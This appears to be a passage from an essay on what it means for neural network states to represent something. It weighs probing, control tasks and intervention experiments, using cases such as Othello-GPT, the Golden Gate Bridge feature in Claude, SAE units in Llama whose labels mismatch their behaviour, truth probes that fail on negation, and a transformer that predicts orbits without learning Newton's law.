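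| Use in the computation | Yes, for a given task | Yes | Yes | Yes, for behaviour in general |
| Possibility of error | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out on purpose |
| What it excludes | Information the task doesn't depend on | Parts whose removal changes nothing | Structures without effects on behaviour | States with no role in the behaviour |

All four definitions exclude a direction that only a researcher's probe can read, which improves on several of the earlier proposals. They also allow a state to represent something in the world but don't require it, so a state that represents a texture or a string of letters can satisfy them.

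They differ most over whether error belongs among the criteria for representation. Yetman considers two maps of Toronto. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, although the map still represents the city. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways works for a driver who stays on them. Yetman concludes that whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure, so error shouldn't be one of the criteria.

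The examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. Harding allows for this by saying that acting on an incorrect representation typically, but not always, makes performance worse. But the examples don't show that a representation could be incapable of error, since the second map is a bad map of Toronto only because its side streets are wrong.

An account of error also helps with the disjunction problem. A state might fire at dogs and at some stuffed toys. For Freiesleben and for Barez and colleagues, the toys only make the state a less perfect match for "dog", whether or not the network has made a mistake. According to Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. This suggests checking what the network does next. If it treats the toy as a dog, for example by predicting that it will bark,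 the network has probably made a mistake. If it predicts that the toy contains stuffing, the state probably represents something broader than dogs.

Another disagreement is about whether the criteria for representation should apply to one task at a time. Harding's do, which suits experiments. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from the station to one shopping centre. This matters because a network's state can look like a representation of coffee on a hundred sentences about cafés and turn out to be something else on the next sentence.

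### Testing for information

Harding tests the information criterion with probes. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, their mutual information is $H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$. A probe's average loss $L$ on new examples (its cross-entropy, measured in bits) can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, $H(Z \mid h)$, so

$$I(Z; h) \ge H(Z) - L.$$

If half of the words are nouns and half are verbs, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech. A probe that fails shows much less, because a better one might succeed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explicitly connects probes to philosophy, saying that they are relevant to representation if representing something is a matter of carrying information about it.

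A powerful probe can also learn to predict a property during its own training, even if the network doesn't represent that property. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model could not represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. For parts of speech, a linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97% accuracy. On the random labels, the linear probe reached only about 71%, but the neural network reached about 93%. The linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore better evidence that the model represents them.

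A control task rules out only the explanation that the probe does well because it can learn arbitrary labels. If a probe for "dog" does well and can't learn random labels, the activation may still carry information about fur rather than dogs.

### Testing for use

To test whether the network uses the information, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about one property and leaves everything else unchanged. If the output gets worse, the network was using that information.

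We can try this on the dog pictures from the beginning. The direction $(1, 1, -1)$ gave a reading of 4 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and the dog on the beach had the activation $(4, 1, 1)$. Subtracting two thirds of the direction gives $(3.33, 0.33, 1.67)$, with a reading of 2. That is halfway between the two groups, so a probe can no longer detect whether there is a dog. Subtracting four thirds would give a reading of 0, which would replace "dog" with "no dog" instead of removing the information.

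Both experiments are useful, but removing the information lets us predict only that the network will do worse, while replacing it lets us predict what the network will do instead. In the waltzes example, changing the reading for that word from verb to noun should make BERT accept the sentence. If it does, this supports the claim that BERT had wrongly represented the word as a verb.

One difficulty with removing information is that the later layers might read the property differently from the probe. Harding therefore requires that the information go down for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble what those layers do. For example, if the later layers can only take weighted sums, the probes should be linear. Harding leaves open exactly which probes are plausible in general.

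The intervention may also damage other information in the model. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". If this preference disappears when researchers erase the information about which nouns are plural, the model may have been using that information. But the intervention may also have scrambled information about grammatical structure, so that the model can no longer identify the man, not the children, as the subject. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. Nobody can test all other properties, so in practice researchers have to choose the ones most likely to confound the result.

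Freiesleben applies similar standards to *network dissection*, a method that compares the regions of an image where a unit is most active with the regions where people have marked a concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover. Even the best examples shown scored only about 30%, and the method's developers counted anything above 4% as a match. In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

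Freiesleben concludes that there is little evidence that single units represent human concepts. The low matching scores support this well. The small effect of removing units is harder to interpret, because if 37 units carry information about airplanes, removing one leaves most of the information in place. Freiesleben expects removing all 37 to have little effect too, but this is a guess. Harding's test would require removing the information from all 37 units before drawing a conclusion.

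### Inputs that separate rival contents

A state can pass the tests for information and use without our knowing what it represents. Freiesleben describes a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange things. Researchers who look for a direction that separates the basketballs from the rest may find a direction for orange instead. Intervening on it might change how the network classifies basketballs, since the network could use colour to help identify them.

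The researchers need pictures of oranges and of grey basketballs, not more pictures of the kind they already have. If the reading is high for the oranges and low for the grey basketballs, it follows the colour. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) recommends using synthetic pictures for such tests and combining several methods of detecting concepts.

But researchers can only separate a property from rivals they have thought of. Räz considers a network that learned to recognise hangars and airfields and seemed to acquire an airplane detector in the process. Where we see a plane, the network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". If researchers compare "airplane" only with other concepts on a list, and that description isn't on the list, "airplane" may be the best match only because a better one is missing. The experiments below differ mainly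 in which rivals the researchers thought of and managed to exclude.

### Othello and the colour of the discs

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3". They gave it no information about the board or the rules.

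Yetman reports that 99.99% of the moves Othello-GPT proposed were legal. To check whether it had just memorised sequences of moves, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another version without a quarter of the possible games. When tested on all kinds of games, including those left out of its training, this version still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of memorised games could not have achieved.

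The researchers then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, but a small nonlinear network was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time on Othello-GPT with random weights, so its accuracy on the trained model did not come from the probe alone. The model seemed to represent the board, but not along directions.

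*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the labels were the problem. The model predicts both players' moves, and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" exceeded 99% accuracy in the later layers.

The table shows why the same activations can defeat a linear probe for colour.

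| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Relation to the player | Turn $s$ | Relation $m$ | Colour $s \times m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | Mine | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If we plot the combinations of $s$ and $m$ as the corners of a square, the black discs are at two opposite corners and the white discs at the other two. No straight line separates them, so no weighted sum of $s$ and $m$ gives the colour. A nonlinear probe can get the colour by multiplying the two numbers, but the model itself may never compute it. Both probes showed that the activations carry information about colour, but "mine" and "yours" better match how the model stores that information and what it needs for its task.

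In 1,000 test cases, Li, Hopkins and colleagues also altered the model's activations so that the probe read one disc differently. They then compared the moves the model proposed with those that would be legal on a board with that disc changed. By this standard, the model made an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg achieved similar results simply by adding or subtracting the direction for "mine".

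The transcript of a game determines the board, so on every ordinary input, "this disc is mine" is equivalent to some complicated property of the list of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore also produced boards that no legal sequence of moves can reach. The average error was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. If the state only identified one of the transcripts the model might receive, we would have no reason to expect sensible moves on a board that no transcript produces.

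This is strong evidence that the model has a separate variable for each square and combines these variables according to the rules of Othello. But it doesn't show that the variables are about discs. A program generated most of the games without a physical board, so the variables could equally well record the moves. If a board is only an abstract position in a game, these two descriptions may state the same facts.

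Yetman describes a related test with colours by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 examples of colour names with their codes, such as (255, 165, 0) for orange, and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated all the pairings, so that the names were wrong but kept the same relations to each other. The model scored 36%, compared with 13% when they shuffled the names at random. Memorised pairs can't explain this result, which suggests that the model uses relations between names and codes. But because the model does about as well when every colour has the wrong name, the test can't show that the names stand for the colours we see.

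### The Golden Gate Bridge and the capital of Texas

Language models, unlike Othello-GPT, rarely have an exact list of things to represent. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a unit that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it fires at the bridge's name and at descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and also at photographs. No single word or pattern of pixels occurs in all of these inputs, so the unit doesn't just detect a string of letters.

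The unit might still represent bridges or famous landmarks in general, so Templeton and colleagues checked what else it responded to. Its strongest activations occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present, though it could respond weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

They also tested for an effect by fixing the unit at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of answering that it had none. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this shows the model's output depends on the unit. The experiment alone is weak evidence of the unit's exact content, because a unit for "talk about the Golden Gate Bridge" could have the same effect, and the unit never reaches such a high activation without intervention.

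The evidence suggests that the unit represents the Golden Gate Bridge rather than bridges in general, landmarks in general or a particular phrase, but it is less clear about lookalikes. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that people often mistake for the one in San Francisco. If a photograph of the Lisbon bridge made the unit fire strongly and the model then wrote about California, the model would be treating it as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the firing would be an error. If the model wrote about Lisbon instead, the unit might represent red suspension bridges of a certain design. On a theory that uses functions, the answer would also depend on which bridge explains why training preserved the unit.

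Anthropic's researchers used a more specific intervention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Using transcoders, the researchers found a group of units that they labelled "Texas", although that word doesn't occur in the prompt.

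They then replaced the activity of these units with that of the "California" units from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". Swapping in the units for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and swapping in those for the Canadian province of British Columbia produced "Victoria". These swaps are interchange interventions, like those in the example of adding three numbers, and the outputs matched those of an algorithm with a variable for the state or region.

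Such a specific change is better evidence than a model repeatedly mentioning a bridge. If the "Texas" units had only encouraged the model to write about the American South, replacing them with units for California should not have produced the name of California's capital. The researchers also found signs of a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps.

The swap doesn't show whether the variable is about Texas itself or about how people write about Texas. Both interpretations predict "Austin", just as both predicted "Warsaw" before the imagined move to Kraków.

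### The coffee unit and the coffin

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 units for each of the model's 32 layers, and adopted Freiesleben's two conditions as a working definition.

One unit in layer 18 matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on a passage about coffee whether the text was in English, German or Japanese. Across sentences on subjects from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino, its activation was higher the more closely the sentence related to coffee. When the researchers increased its activity, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita". When they reduced it, the model no longer ended a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink grown in Brazil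 with "coffee".

Another unit, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee". It fired on "coffee shop", but also on "coffin". "Coffee" and "coffin" have little in common except that the model's tokens for both begin with "coff". A sample of text in which "coff" nearly always belongs to "coffee" would have made the label look accurate.

The unit's effect on the output shows how to interpret the mismatch. The researchers suppressed the unit and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The model had written about a coffin before the intervention, but now it used other words, such as "casket". If the unit had represented coffee and fired at coffins by mistake, suppressing it should not have prevented the model from writing "coffin". If it had represented coffins, we might have expected the subject to change as well as the word. Ronge and colleagues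 conclude that the unit represents the token, a proximal property.

Their experiment leaves open the smaller question of whether the unit concerns a token the model has read or one it is about to write. Layer 29 is close to the output, and in the funeral sentence the model chose the next word before reading "coff", so the unit may help produce the token as well as respond to it.

This unit could easily count as a feature for coffee under a loose reading of the definitions by Freiesleben or by Barez and colleagues. It is active when coffee comes up, and changing it should affect whether the model writes the word. Neither definition specifies how many other things may activate it. The coffin example reveals this problem because it separates the token from the drink, and the word "casket" then indicates which of the two the later layers use.

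Ronge and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. A unit labelled "Morocco" also fired at "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired at the exposure of a photograph, and suppressing it made the model avoid the word "exposure" in a text about cameras. Another, labelled as drinks such as wine and coffee, did not fire at the word "coffee" alone but fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. That unit might represent something to do with drinking, which is a property of the world but not the one its label describes.

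Labels also failed to distinguish similar units. Layer 18 alone had five units whose labels mentioned coffee. For each, the researchers chose ten words that should suit its label better than the others, such as "WiFi" for the unit about café culture. After they adjusted for the units' different scales, the unit with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists. A unit with a label about climate change fired on over 96% of all tokens, so its firing was little evidence that a text concerned the climate.

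Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to look for problems, so they don't show how common such problems are. They also found units for sadness and for hypothetical statements whose labels fitted both their activations and their effects. But the results do show that a label alone doesn't reveal whether it fits its unit in both ways. The units that passed were also tested against only a few alternative contents. For example, the coffee unit in layer 18 responds to Japanese, so it probably doesn't represent a particular English token, but its sentences don't separate coffee from the things people usually write about coffee.

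### Truth and the word "not"

Some researchers have tried to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, partly in the hope of detecting lies. They collect true and false sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and train a probe to distinguish the model's activations on the true sentences from those on the false ones. Azaria and Mitchell reported in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) that such probes worked on subjects they had not been trained on.

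Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes of this kind on negated sentences and found that they were often about as accurate as guessing. Adding "not" reverses whether a sentence is true but changes little else, so a probe that detects truth should classify negated sentences correctly.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found that several language models separate true from false sentences along two directions. One reading, $g$, is high for true sentences and low for false ones. The other, $q$, does the same for ordinary sentences but the reverse for negated ones. In a simplified version, with all readings at +1 or −1, we get:

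| Sentence | True? | $g$ | $q$ | $g + q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the training sentences contain no negations, $g$ and $q$ always agree, so the training data doesn't favor a probe that uses one over a probe that uses the other. A probe that adds them works perfectly on such sentences but can't distinguish between negated ones. A probe that uses only $q$ gets every negated sentence wrong.

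The reading $q$ is high whenever Paris appears with France, regardless of what the sentence claims about them. It could represent whether the sentence would be true without the "not", or just that the two names often occur together. The probes' original success may therefore have come from detecting word statistics instead of truth. Negated sentences separate the two, and probes trained on sentences with and without "not" can find $g$.

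Even $g$ is not the only property that could fit the readings. Most true sentences in such collections are also widely believed, and people are more likely to write them down. A direction for "what most people would agree with" would give the same readings unless the test included common misconceptions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets further conditions for a state to count as a belief. Besides being accurate and used, the state should be coherent, so that the readings for a sentence and its negation fit together, and uniform across subjects. The paper treats Harding's criterion of misrepresentation as redundant for this purpose. These standards would have excluded the probes that fail on "not", but a direction for popular opinion might meet most of them.

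### Orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict the world accurately without representing the properties that a physicist would use to explain it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted their future positions very well, including in systems it had not seen. The researchers asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, on which the force between two bodies is

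$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to output the force on a planet, then searched for a simple formula that fit its outputs. If the model already organised its predictions around masses and distances, it should have learned the new task easily and applied what it learned to other systems. But the formula did not resemble Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas. They conclude that the model relies on rules that work for particular cases rather than on a general law.

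This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without representing force, but it doesn't show that the model represents only the numbers it receives. The model could represent other properties of the solar system, such as the shapes and speeds of orbits, which Kepler described decades before Newton explained them. It could use these to predict where a planet will be without having a variable for the force on it. The test also measures what the model learns most readily from additional training, so it can't rule out a variable for force that this training failed to use.

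The same researchers applied their method to models trained on Othello. After further training to output the board, a model sometimes produced one with the wrong discs but exactly the same legal moves as the real board. This suggests that models may represent which moves are legal next rather than which discs are "mine" and "yours", a possibility the original probes did not test. The earlier interventions are evidence against this for the model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied, because changing a single disc in its representation changed the legal moves as the rules require. But a model trained only to produce legal moves does not need to distinguish two boards until their legal moves differ.
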